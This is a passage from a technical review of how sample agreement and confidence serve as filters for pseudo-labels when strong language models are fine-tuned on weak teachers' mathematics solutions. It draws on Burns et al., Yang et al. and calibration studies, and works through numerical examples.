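In the roommates example, wrong answers have a total probability of at least 95%, and the answer 15 alone has 93%. If the total is exactly 95%, L is 0.95 / 0.93, or about 1.02, and an answer would need a probability above 98% to be certain to be correct. But a researcher can't calculate L without the answer key. For charts where the most common answer was wrong, Khanbayov and Kurban report a median L of 1.33 to 1.50, which would put the threshold at 67–75%. These figures are doubtful, because they also describe L as unmeasured in their limitations section.

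Rewording a mathematics problem is equivalent to redrawing a chart. Suppose the model gives two answers to each of five wordings of the roommates problem, and only two of the wordings cause it to overlook the word "twice". If the wrong answer, 15, has a probability of 93% on those two wordings and 5% on the other three, its average probability falls to 40%. If the right answer, 25, has a probability of 5% on those two and 93% on the other three, its average rises to 58%. The right answer would then usually be the most common, and agreement would be low enough to mark the question as doubtful.

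*Paraphrase and Solve* (2024) uses this approach, dividing a fixed number of samples among several paraphrases. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) also gives an answer more credit if the model still reaches it after a substantial rewording than after a slight one. An earlier method, described in *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know* (2023), only changes people's names in arithmetic problems. This preserves the meaning but seems unlikely to help a model that overlooks the word "twice". The chart results also suggest that changing how a problem expresses the relationship between quantities is more useful than changing superficial details.

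Some evidence suggests that many errors depend on wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), models correctly answered at least one paraphrase of 38–74% of the questions they had missed in the original wording. Repeatedly sampling the original question might also have produced some of those right answers. Paraphrasing also made the questions harder on average. In one set of results, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 89.7%.

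Restating a mathematics problem is less reliable than redrawing a chart because a language model usually writes the paraphrases. A model that overlooks "twice" might leave it out of the paraphrase, and every later sample would then give the correct answer to a different problem. Using a program to generate the wordings from the underlying equation, J = 2B + 5, would be safer, but someone would have to write down the equation first.

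Rewording the question also won't help when the error doesn't depend on the wording. If a model treats a denominator of x − 2 as ruling out every number up to 2, it will probably give the wrong answer however the question is phrased. Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that redrawing a chart likewise can't correct an error that appears in every style.

### Ranking questions when agreement is too high

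Agreement can help rank questions even when it overstates accuracy. All twelve of Ding's correlations were positive, and GPT-4.1 had an approximate AUROC of 0.74 on AIME even though its mean agreement was 0.46 and only 17% of its majority answers were right. A researcher who only needs the questions the model most likely answered correctly can set a higher agreement threshold without correcting the inflated values.

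Agreement can also help decide how much to sample. In Ding's data, stopping once the samples reached a consensus reduced the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8 without changing the error rate. Agreement was less useful for deciding which GPQA questions to pass to a more expensive model. Choosing them by agreement gave at most 36% accuracy, compared with 34% for choosing at random and 40% for using GPT-4.1 mini on every question.

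Agreement can't be used to rank answers that are all unanimous. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, with 500 unanimous right answers, 100 unanimous wrong ones and some disagreement on the other 400. Keeping only the unanimous answers gives a precision of 83%, and the threshold can't be made stricter. If a larger model gives unanimous right answers to 200 more questions but makes the same 100 unanimous errors, precision rises only to 88%.

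Raising precision among the unanimous answers requires a signal other than agreement. Filtering them by P(True), with an AUROC of 0.66, would raise precision from 83% to about 87%. Filtering by the two-model classifier, with an AUROC of 0.83, would raise it to about 93%, but training that classifier requires an answer key. Both estimates assume that the filter keeps 80% of the 500 unanimous right answers and that scores follow the same bell curves as in the earlier conversion.

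## What fine-tuning on weak labels does to confidence

Nearly all the measurements so far come from models that never learned from a weaker teacher. Fine-tuning on weak labels can change how well a student's confidence predicts correctness. The student may learn to repeat the teacher's mistakes. Its probabilities may become more extreme, which raises agreement among its samples on right and wrong answers alike. Its solutions may become so similar that ten samples contain little more information than one. In each case, a wrong answer can reach high agreement without any new evidence for it.

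### Inherited errors

When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students directly on weak labels, the students' agreement with their teacher was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is possible only if they shared some of its errors. For example, if a teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student gives the same answer on 80%, the two share errors on at least 10% of the questions. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although all trained on the same kind of labels.

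This example uses made-up numbers to show how copying the teacher affects an agreement filter. Before fine-tuning, the student gives the right answer to a question 50% of the time and the teacher's favorite wrong answer 20% of the time. The teacher gives the right answer 10% of the time and that wrong answer 80% of the time. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the student halfway between its old behavior and the teacher's. The table shows how often each answer would then appear in at least 6 of 10 samples, by the same calculation as before.

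| | Right answer, share of samples | Right answer passes | Teacher's error, share of samples | Teacher's error passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before | 50% | 38% | 20% | 0.6% |
| Teacher | 10% | 0.01% | 80% | 97% |
| Student after | 30% | 5% | 50% | 38% |

Across many questions like this one, 98% of the pseudo-labels that pass would be right before fine-tuning and 11% afterwards. Average agreement would barely reflect this drop, because the most common answer has a 50% share both times.

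The result is worse if the weak labels are always the teacher's most likely answer, which is how Burns and colleagues made their chess labels, because every label for this question is then wrong. The halfway student gives the right answer 25% of the time and the error 60% of the time, and the error passes the filter 63% of the time.

Now suppose the teacher is just as inaccurate, but its errors are scattered. It gives the right answer 10% of the time and nine different wrong answers 10% each, including the one the student already gave 20% of the time. Halfway between the two, the student gives the right answer 30% of the time and its most common wrong answer 15%. That wrong answer passes the filter 0.1% of the time, and 97% of the pseudo-labels that pass are right. The right answer still passes 5% of the time, so the filter keeps far fewer examples than before, but they are about as reliable.

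Real fine-tuning differs from averaging two models question by question because the student learns patterns from many weak labels and applies them to other questions. The damage therefore depends on whether the teacher's errors follow a pattern the student can learn. Scattered errors may do less damage than the example suggests, because they contain little pattern to learn.

Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial teachers. In one experiment, the teacher and student were simple classifiers given the same numerical summary of each science question, but the teacher used only part of it. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher's errors exactly, and it was barely more accurate than the teacher. When the labels were equally accurate but their errors were random, the student became substantially more accurate than the labels.

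Further tests gave similar results. When all the wrong labels were on the longest questions, an easy pattern to learn, students began copying them much sooner than they copied a real weak model's errors. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. Burns and colleagues also wrote the teacher's guess into each question, which made it trivial to copy, and the average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002.

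These were classification tasks. In mathematics, habitually overlooking the word "twice" probably resembles the errors that are easy to learn, and an occasional multiplication slip resembles the random ones. The habitual error also produces high agreement among sampled answers.

When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised the final PGR by about 15 percentage points. Finding that point requires the true labels, and stopping based on accuracy on the weak labels achieved only about a third of that gain.

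### More extreme probabilities

Fine-tuning makes the training solutions more probable, and it can also make the model more confident in whatever it was already likely to write on new questions.

To separate this from copying, suppose fine-tuning squares the probability of every answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the leading answer has 50% and the others have 30% and 20%, the leading answer rises to 66%. Its chance of appearing in at least 6 of 10 samples goes from 38% to 77%, whether it is right or wrong. More answers therefore pass the old threshold, but the vote doesn't become more accurate in the long run because the most probable answer is still the same. If the model was underconfident before fine-tuning, this could improve its calibration.

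*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 12 confidence scores before and after fine-tuning six models, including Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-14B, for translation, reading comprehension and GSM8K. The fine-tuning used true reference answers rather than weak labels.

The average log-probability of the tokens tended to rise over successive passes through the training data, whether or not the outputs improved, which is largely consistent with the sharpening argument. In the study, a change counts as relative overconfidence if an output's score rises while its quality falls, and as relative underconfidence if the reverse happens. With Llama 3.1-8B on reading comprehension, 51% of the changes showed relative overconfidence and 12% showed relative underconfidence.

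On GSM8K, the tilt toward overconfident changes was much smaller. Overconfident changes were more common for Llama (7% against 3%), but underconfident changes were slightly more common for Qwen 2.5-14B (7% against 4%). So there is some evidence of sharpening in mathematics, but it is far weaker than the evidence from reading comprehension.

According to the study, scores rise because fine-tuning concentrates probability on a single target text. An output can then get a high score because it resembles the training data. On GSM8K, confidence was slightly higher for questions closer to the training set. In self-training, this effect would favor solutions written in the teacher's style, including wrong ones.

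In the study, scores based on consistency tended the opposite way, towards underconfidence. The experimenters ran the model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and measured how much the wording varied. This need not contradict the idea that fine-tuning raises agreement, because they did not measure how often the final answer changed.

The direction of this result is also doubtful. Variation is high when a model is inconsistent, so its sign must be reversed before it can serve as a confidence score, and the published figures suggest that the experimenters didn't do this. For Qwen 2.5-14B before fine-tuning, the AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.687 for token probability and 0.317 for token entropy, which measures uncertainty. The two add up to almost exactly 1, as they would if one score were the reverse of the other. If the study also left the sign of variation unchanged, a model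 whose outputs became more consistent would appear to have lost confidence. The reported underconfidence would then be the rise in consistency that sharpening predicts.

The same problem affects the study's main count, in which scores became worse at ranking outputs in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104. If several scores are reversed copies of others, we would expect a nearly even split regardless of what fine-tuning does.

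*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) traces poor calibration after fine-tuning to the model's prior knowledge, and proposes different training strategies for data the model already knows and data it doesn't. A strong student may be especially prone to overconfidence for this reason, since the hope in weak-to-strong training is that it already knows much of the material.

### Less varied solutions

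A student can also lose some of the different ways it used to solve a problem. Yang and colleagues found signs of this in a version of Llama2-70b trained on its own solutions to GSM8K questions. The model wrote the first of these solutions with four of the weak teacher's solutions in its prompt as examples. The experimenters then kept the model's solutions whose final answers matched the teacher's.

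After two rounds of this training, the model produced ten samples per question at temperature 1.0. Grouping solutions with similar wording showed that the ten samples were nearly the same on more than 36% of the questions. Another version, trained on both the teacher's solutions and its own, gave more varied samples. At least one of its ten samples was right on 86.3% of the test questions, compared with 81.1% for the less varied model, although its single most likely solution was right slightly less often (62.6% against 63.8%).

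Yang and colleagues took the questions for the diversity test from the half of the dataset used to train the student, so some of the sameness may come from memorized solutions. The finding is still just as relevant to a filter, because the filter often runs on those same questions. But the test compared wording rather than final answers, so it shows a loss of variety without measuring the expected rise in agreement.

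To see why the loss matters, suppose a student uses three methods equally often, and on each question two of them lead to the right answer and the third to one particular wrong answer. A single sample is right 67% of the time, and a majority vote over ten samples is right 86% of the time if ties are broken at random. Average agreement is about 0.7.

Suppose fine-tuning then leaves the student with only one of the three methods on each question, and which one it keeps has nothing to do with whether it works. A single sample is still right 67% of the time, but all ten samples now agree on every question (agreement is 1.0), so the vote is also right only 67% of the time.

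This is more harmful than the sharpening in the earlier example, which left the most probable answer unchanged. It also affects single-sample accuracy differently from copying. A researcher who checked only single-sample accuracy would find no change, even though voting was no longer more accurate than a single sample and agreement no longer distinguished between questions.

### Calibration relative to the teacher

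A model's ordinary training objective gives some reason to expect it to be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why this applies to agreement among sampled answers. Suppose that, on a set of questions, 70% of a model's samples agree on an answer, but only 60% of those majority answers are right. The model could predict its training text better by giving those answers slightly less probability. If that adjustment is easy to learn, training should already have corrected the mismatch.

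The argument holds only if the model can roughly estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. This is plausible for a one-word reply, but in mathematics the answer may depend on a calculation that the model hasn't done yet. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that agreement would no longer be calibrated when the model writes out its reasoning, and their experiments supported this.

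With weak labels, the same objective rewards the student for matching its confidence in an answer to how often the teacher gives that answer, because the training text now contains the teacher's answers. Suppose the student has 80% confidence on a group of questions and matches the weak labels 80% of the time, but only half of those labels are right. At most 70% of the student's answers can then be right, so its confidence is too high even though it equals its rate of agreement with the labels.

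Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried to limit how far a student's calibration can move from its teacher's. They use marginal calibration error (MCE), which compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies for every possible label and adds up the gaps. It runs from 0 to 2, and with two labels it is twice the ECE. Their theorem states that

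|MCE(student) − MCE(teacher)| ≤ 2 × √(1 − e^(−d))

where d is the average divergence between their predictions. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities. For one question, it is

Σ t × log(t / s), summed over the possible labels

where t and s are the teacher's and student's probabilities for a label.

A divergence of 0.01 sounds small. It is roughly what results if the teacher always gives one of two labels 70% and the student gives it 63%. With d = 0.01, the right-hand side is

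2 × √(1 − e^(−0.01)) ≈ 0.20

or 0.10 in terms of ECE. The smallest teachers in the experiments had an ECE of 0.042 and 0.049, so the theorem would allow the student's calibration error to be about three times the teacher's. Because of the square root, reducing the allowed gap to a tenth requires a divergence about a hundred times smaller.

The inequality needs a further condition. For example, if a teacher gives both labels 50% on every question and each label is right half of the time, the teacher's ECE is 0. If a student gives the right label 51% every time, the divergence is only 0.0002, so the inequality limits the student's ECE to 0.014. But the student always picks the right label with 51% confidence, so its ECE is 0.49.

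The formula limits how much the two models' probabilities can differ. Calibration also depends on how often answers with a given confidence are right, and that can change a lot even when the probabilities barely do. The theorem is therefore a reasonable guide when the student copies the teacher's mistakes along with its probabilities, but it doesn't hold for every student that gives similar probabilities.

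Yao and colleagues ran their experiments on small GPT-2 and Pythia models, the largest of which had about a billion parameters or slightly more. The models had to predict which of two replies people would prefer as more harmless. The researchers used one set of 4,000 examples for fine-tuning on true labels, another for the weak labels and a third for testing.

Larger students tended to have a higher ECE. For a given student, ECE first fell and then rose as the teacher got larger. Yao and colleagues suggest that this reflects a trade-off, in which a larger teacher may be worse calibrated but makes predictions closer to the student's.

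As students trained for longer on labels from the smallest teacher in each family, their accuracy and ECE both fell towards the teacher's level. GPT-2-XL eventually became less accurate than its teacher, GPT-2-Base, which was 90.95% accurate. ECE alone would have made the longer training look like an improvement.

These teachers were well calibrated, so the experiments don't show how a badly calibrated teacher would affect a student. The student also learned from the teacher's probability for each reply, which indicated how uncertain each label was. Written solutions to mathematics problems usually don't include this information.

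### Reinforcing the student's own predictions

If copying is the main danger, one remedy is to let the student overrule the teacher. The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues does this by training the student partly on its own predictions:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own choice)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is lowest when the student's probabilities match the target. The student's own choice is its prediction rounded to a definite yes or no, and α is the weight it gets. The formula is equivalent to training on a single blended target:

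target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own choice

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 20% and the student gives it 70%, which rounds to 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student towards 20%. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 80%, so the student becomes more confident in its answer. If the teacher had given "yes" 90%, the target would be 97.5%. At this weight, the teacher can no longer reverse the student's choice, but it still affects how confident the student becomes.

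Over the first fifth of training, Burns and colleagues gradually raised α from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. The weak labels therefore dominate at the start, when the student is still learning what the task is. They adjusted the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which matches the balance of labels in their datasets.

When teacher and student disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so favoring the student's answer helps only if the student is right in most of these disagreements. The results fit this. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It also helped little or did some harm when teacher and student were close in size, and on tasks where larger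 models do worse even with true labels.

The gain came mainly from copying fewer of the teacher's mistakes. The method had much less effect when the teacher's guess was written into the question, with an average PGR of only about 0.05.

Higher accuracy doesn't make the student's confidence a better filter. The loss treats the student's choice as certain whether or not it is right, so it can raise confidence in the student's own errors while removing errors learned from the teacher. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures only accuracy and would not show this. High confidence is then partly a product of the loss, so it is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

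The method doesn't transfer directly to mathematics. Yang and colleagues point out that it was designed for a fixed set of labels, whereas a written solution can end in any number. The rounding rule also requires knowing what share of the answers should be "yes".

Training a student on its own majority answers is a looser version of the same idea. It also replaces an uncertain prediction with a definite target and depends on the student being right more often than the teacher when they disagree. But with open-ended answers, the two can disagree and both be wrong, so the student's disagreement is weaker evidence that it is right.

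### Measurements in mathematics

No one appears to have published measurements of a model's calibration in mathematics before and after fine-tuning on a weak teacher's labels. The closest results are for other kinds of training.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions, using models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and tests that included GSM8K. Agreement was reliably calibrated only in base models that answered in a word or a sentence, not in base models that wrote out their reasoning or in instruction-tuned models. A student model working on mathematics may therefore have poorly calibrated agreement before it sees a weak label.

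For token probabilities, the GSM8K results in *Confident in a Confidence Score* come closest to a direct comparison, though they measure ranking rather than calibration. A score of 0 means a random order and 1 means a perfect one, and scores can be negative. After fine-tuning on true solutions, the average token probability ranked answers worse in four of the six models. The score fell by 0.26 for Llama 3.1-8B, but rose for the two largest models, by 0.13 for Gemma 2-9B and 0.22 for Qwen 2.5-14B. The paper warns that scores from before fine-tuning may not mean much, because the models were not yet doing the task.

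*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked at agreement after training on true labels. The experimenters fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on MATH solutions, took the 16 most frequent answers to each problem, and checked how often the answers at each rank were right. Based on the results, they treat the model as approximately calibrated. This supports using frequency to rank answers after training on true labels. With weak labels, an answer might be frequent only because the teacher often gave it.

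Evidence on stated confidence is also indirect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked base and instruction-tuned models for their confidence in three ways. The tuned models were significantly worse calibrated, whatever chat format the prompt used. *Thinking, Faithful and Stable* (2025) rewarded Qwen3-0.6B for matching its stated confidence to its accuracy, and the average gap between stated confidence and outcome on 100 MATH problems fell from 0.38 to 0.29. So further training can make stated confidence in mathematics more accurate when it targets confidence directly, which weak labels made up only of solutions don't do.

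A researcher can avoid part of the problem by taking the confidence score from a model that has not seen the weak labels. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from a base model to calibrate its tuned version without labeled data. A copy of the student from before the weak-label training can also show whether an answer that now has high agreement was already common. In the first example of this section, the share of the teacher's error rose from 20% in the old student to 50% in the new one. A right answer learned from the teacher would rise in the same way, so the comparison can show which answers the training made more common, but not which of them are wrong.

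## Agreement filters in weak-to-strong mathematical training

In weak-to-strong training for mathematics, Yang and colleagues filtered first by whether the weak teacher and the strong student agreed (Stage I), and then by how often the student's answers agreed with each other (Stage II). Their figures are detailed enough to examine the two filters separately.

The student was Llama2-70b, and the three teachers were Llama2-7b, Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b. The student's half of the data had 7,000 questions from GSM8K or 6,000 from MATH. These models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are far behind current ones. Even after fine-tuning on true solutions, Llama2-70b solved only about 72% of the GSM8K test and 18% of the MATH test, according to the published PGR values. In experiments by Wang, Luo and colleagues, the much smaller Qwen3-8B was right 94% of the time on GSM8K.

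### Stage I: matching the teacher's answer

Stage I has four steps:

1. The teacher writes a solution to every question in the student's half.
2. The student reads four of the teacher's solutions, picked at random, and then writes its own solution to every question.
3. A program keeps the questions on which the two final answers match.
4. The experimenters fine-tune copies of the student on the teacher's solutions to these questions, on the student's own solutions, or on both.

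Llama2-70b solved 18% of the GSM8K test without examples and 56% when given four example solutions by Gemma-2b, which solved only 25% itself. Nobody had checked whether the four solutions were right, so they probably helped mainly by showing Llama2-70b how to lay out its work.

The filter was accurate on GSM8K, where matching answers were right 89.8% of the time with Llama2-7b as the teacher, 88.0% with Gemma-2b and 92.4% with Mistral-7b. On MATH, only 46.1% of matching answers were right with Llama2-7b.

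The published MATH figures for the other two teachers are even lower, at 30–32% for Gemma-2b and about 25% for Mistral-7b, but they don't measure the filter alone because they include questions that failed it. Only 448 of the 6,000 questions passed with Gemma-2b and 584 with Mistral-7b. This was too little training data, so Yang and colleagues added randomly chosen questions on which the answers did not match, for totals of 1,000 and 2,000.

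Other figures in the paper allow an estimate of the filter's own precision. Gemma-2b gave the right answer to 644 of the 6,000 questions. If x of those were among the 448 matches, the remaining 644 − x were spread over 5,552 other questions, and the experimenters drew 552 of these. Since 304 of the teacher's 1,000 solutions in the mixture had the right answer,

x + (552 / 5,552) × (644 − x) ≈ 304

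This gives an x of about 267, so about 60% of the matches were right. The same calculation gives about 63% for Mistral-7b. Both rates are much higher than the teachers' own accuracy of 11% and 14% on these questions, but about two in five pseudo-labels would still be wrong.

Precision is lower on MATH mainly because the models share fewer right answers. With Gemma-2b as the teacher, the two models gave the same wrong answer to about 3% of the MATH questions and were both right on about 4%. On GSM8K, they gave the same wrong answer to roughly 2–3% of the questions and were both right on 14–25%. The GSM8K estimates assume that the models did about as well on these questions as on the test. Both would be right on about 14% if their successes were unrelated, and on about 25% if the student solved everything the teacher could.

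### Why a match between two models is stronger evidence

Yang and colleagues argue that if two differently trained models give the same answer to an open-ended question, that answer is more likely to be right. Their argument depends on three premises.

One, which majority voting within one model also relies on, is that unrelated mistakes rarely give the same number.

Agreement filtering also assumes that the two models make different mistakes. Ten samples from one model can't meet this assumption if the model misreads the question every time.

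The last condition is that neither model gets its answer from the other. If the student has learned an answer from the teacher, their agreement shows only that the training worked.

Suppose a student model misreads one question in ten and a teacher model misreads three in ten. Each model misreads the same questions in every sample, and misreading a given question always leads to the same wrong answer, whichever model does it. Neither model makes any other mistakes. The table shows what different filters would keep.

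| Filter | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's samples all agree | 90% of questions | 10% of questions | 90% |
| The teacher matches, and its misreadings are unrelated to the student's | 63% | 3% | 95% |
| The teacher matches, and it misreads everything the student misreads | 70% | 10% | 88% |

A less accurate teacher can therefore improve the student's labels if it makes different mistakes. If it shares all of the student's mistakes, the filter removes only right answers, and precision falls below what the student achieves alone.

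Shared training can make the second premise false. In an extreme case from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two Llama models, one apparently built on the other's language model, gave the same wrong option on 97% of the multiple-choice questions that both missed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* used a compression program to measure how much the open-ended responses of 38 models had in common. Pairs with less in common also tended to share fewer wrong answers on separate tests, though the relationship was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning). Fine-tuning a student on its teacher's solutions probably makes the two more alike in this respect.

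The first comparison in Stage I avoids most of this problem, because the student has seen only four of the teacher's solutions, in its prompt. On GSM8K, Yang and colleagues ran a second round comparing two copies of the student, Llama2-70b, one fine-tuned on the teacher's solutions and the other on the student's own. Both copies had trained on the same final answers, 8–12% of which were wrong. When they agree on a question with a wrong training answer, they may be repeating that answer. Yang and colleagues don't give the accuracy of the second-round data, but retraining on it raised test accuracy by 0.8 to 3.8 points.

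In direct comparisons, agreement with a second model predicts correctness better than a model's agreement with itself. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested several signals for whether a model's answer to a GSM8K question was right. Checking whether a second model gave the same answer had an average AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.728 for the variation among ten samples from the first model.

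But the checker in these pairs was always the more accurate model. In one pair, the checker was right 90% of the time and the model it checked was right 37% of the time, so the checker's answers were almost as good as an answer key. Gorbett and Jana did not test a weaker model as the checker.

A match with a weak teacher is good evidence that an answer is right, but the teacher also fails to match many right answers, so a mismatch is poor evidence of an error. By the GSM8K estimates above, Gemma-2b would match the student on 25–45% of the student's right answers and 4–8% of its wrong ones. Filtering by agreement would therefore discard more than half of the right answers. Although 88% of the matches are right, agreement predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.68.

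As Tan and colleagues found, a second model can also expose errors that the first one repeats. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared responses from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the 5% of cases where a model's own samples varied least, the other models disagreed with it more when it was wrong. In a further test, a second model less than half the size of the first still improved the ranking of right and wrong answers.

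The improvement on GSM8K was small, but Hamidieh and colleagues compared the meaning of whole responses rather than matching final answers. Two correct solutions can differ a lot in their written steps, so the result is weak evidence about how well matching final answers would work.

### How much the filter contributed

Training on all of a weak teacher's solutions often works badly in mathematics. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo did not learn any mathematical reasoning from weak models. Yang and colleagues got mixed results from the same approach, and their comparison with an answer key shows how much a perfect filter would have helped.

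The table gives GSM8K test accuracy after one round of fine-tuning.

| Training data | Llama2-7b as teacher | Gemma-2b as teacher | Mistral-7b as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the teacher's solutions | 42.4% | 29.0% | 61.3% |
| Teacher's solutions with matching answers | 53.7% | 42.9% | 66.0% |
| Teacher's solutions with right answers | 54.2% | 46.4% | 67.6% |
| All of the student's solutions | 59.1% | 58.6% | 62.3% |
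| Student's solutions with matching answers | 61.7% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Student's solutions with right answers | 64.3% | 63.9% | 66.6% |

Keeping only the teacher's solutions whose answers matched the student's gave 74–96% of the improvement that an answer key would have given. For the student's own solutions, the share was 72% with Mistral-7b as the teacher, 50% with Llama2-7b and 11% with Gemma-2b. The shares probably differ because the filter can only confirm correct answers that the teacher also reaches. Gemma-2b solves about a quarter of the questions, so most of what the student could solve by itself never entered the training set.

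Much of the improvement from Stage I comes from using the student's solutions instead of the teacher's, rather than from the agreement filter. With Gemma-2b as the teacher, this switch alone raised accuracy from 29.0% to 58.6%. Filtering the student's solutions added only 0.6 points.

On MATH, filtering by agreement sometimes lowered accuracy. Training on all 6,000 of Mistral-7b's solutions gave 14.4% accuracy, training on the 584 with matching answers gave 12.4%, and training on the 861 with correct answers gave 16.6%. With Gemma-2b, the figures were 10.0%, 11.0% and 15.6%. The matching sets were both smaller and less accurate than the sets chosen with the answer key, so these results can't separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of having fewer examples. The test had only 500 problems, so a difference of two points is ten problems.

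### Right answers with flawed steps

Yang and colleagues measured how many of the filtered solutions had sound reasoning by having GPT-4o grade up to 1,000 from each set. They counted a solution as sound only if none of its steps contained an error.

| Dataset and teacher | Right final answer | Sound solutions by the teacher | Sound solutions by the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama2-7b | 89.8% | 72.5% | 76.5% |
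| GSM8K, Gemma-2b | 88.0% | 73.1% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7b | 92.4% | 80.1% | 77.9% |
| MATH, Llama2-7b | 46.1% | 32.0% | 39.2% |

If every sound solution ends in the right answer, 13–19% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers contain a flawed step. On MATH, the figure is about 31% for the teacher's solutions and 15% for the student's. These are rough estimates because GPT-4o will have misjudged some solutions, but they suggest that requiring two models to agree leaves a good deal of unsound reasoning in the training data.

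The soundness of the steps also does not explain which solutions work best for training. The teacher's and student's filtered solutions cover the same questions and have the same final answers. With Gemma-2b as the teacher, they are also almost equally sound, at 73.1% and 73.8%. Yet training on the student's solutions gave 59.2% accuracy, compared with 42.9% for the teacher's. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions similar to those it would write itself.

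*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) found that weak teachers that reasoned in a structured way improved stronger students, regardless of the teachers' size or how often their final answers were right. A filter that checks only final answers can't select for structured reasoning.

### Stage II: preference pairs

Stage II starts from the copy of the student trained on both kinds of solution, because its samples are more varied than those of the copy trained only on its own solutions. This student answers each question ten times at a temperature of 1.0. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label if its agreement is at least 0.6; otherwise the program discards the question.

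Each training example pairs a chosen (preferred) solution with a rejected one. One solution comes from the weak teacher and the other is sampled from the student. If the teacher's answer matches the pseudo-label, its solution is chosen, and the rejected one is a student solution with a different answer. Otherwise, the teacher's solution is rejected, and the chosen one is a student solution whose answer matches the pseudo-label.

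In the roommates problem, the teacher leaves out "twice" and answers 15. The paper shows two of the student's solutions that reach 25. One doubles 10 and adds 5, and the other defines x as Bob's number of roommates and calculates 2x + 5. If eight of the ten samples end in 25, the program pairs one of those eight with the teacher's wrong solution. The training should make the student less likely to overlook "twice".

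The same rules can also produce harmful pairs. This table applies them to other possible answers to the roommates problem.

| Student's ten answers | Teacher's answer | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 eight times, 15 twice | 15 | Student's 25 | Teacher's 15 |
| 25 eight times, 15 twice | 25 | Teacher's 25 | Student's 15 |
| 15 eight times, 25 twice | 25 | Student's 15 | Teacher's 25 |
| 15 eight times, 25 twice | 15 | Teacher's 15 | Student's 25 |
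| 15 ten times | 15 | No pair | No pair |
| 25 five times, 15 five times | Either | Discarded | Discarded |

In the third and fourth rows, the training teaches the student to prefer a wrong solution to a right one. The fourth row applies when the student has inherited the teacher's mistake but still occasionally gets the question right. If it makes the mistake every time, as in the fifth row, there is no sample to reject, so the question drops out of the training and the mistake remains.

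Yang and colleagues trained on these pairs in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the chosen solution more probable relative to the rejected one by minimizing

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under a copy from before this training, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and β controls the strength of the preference. Only the difference between the two terms counts, so the loss can fall even while the chosen solution becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. ORPO, a variant, adds ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen solution, which works against this.

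| Dataset and teacher | After Stage I | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama2-7b | 62.6% | 66.2% (+3.6) | 68.2% (+5.5) |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2b | 56.0% | 64.5% (+8.5) | 63.9% (+7.9) |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7b | 68.4% | 71.0% (+2.6) | 72.2% (+3.8) |
| MATH, Llama2-7b | 14.0% | 12.0% (−2.0) | 15.0% (+1.0) |
| MATH, Gemma-2b | 14.2% | 11.6% (−2.6) | 16.0% (+1.8) |
| MATH, Mistral-7b | 14.8% | 13.4% (−1.4) | 17.0% (+2.2) |

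Both methods clearly improved accuracy on GSM8K. On MATH, DPO lowered accuracy with all three teachers and ORPO raised it with all three. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to DPO's lack of a term that keeps the chosen solutions probable. The ORPO gains were small, between 5 and 11 more problems out of 500. Because the two methods gave opposite results on MATH, the change in accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the pseudo-labels were right.

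### What happened without the teacher's solutions

Yang and colleagues also tried taking both solutions in each DPO preference pair from the student, on GSM8K with Llama2-7b as the teacher. Accuracy fell from 62.62% to 62.40%, or three test questions. It had risen by 3.57 points when the pairs included the teacher's solutions.

This result suggests that the student's agreement with itself was not enough to produce the Stage II gains. When both solutions come from the student, the chosen one has the student's most common answer and the rejected one has a rarer answer, so training mostly reinforces a preference the student already has. A wrong solution from the teacher can show the student a mistake to avoid, so the weak teacher was still useful, often for its mistakes, after the student had overtaken it.

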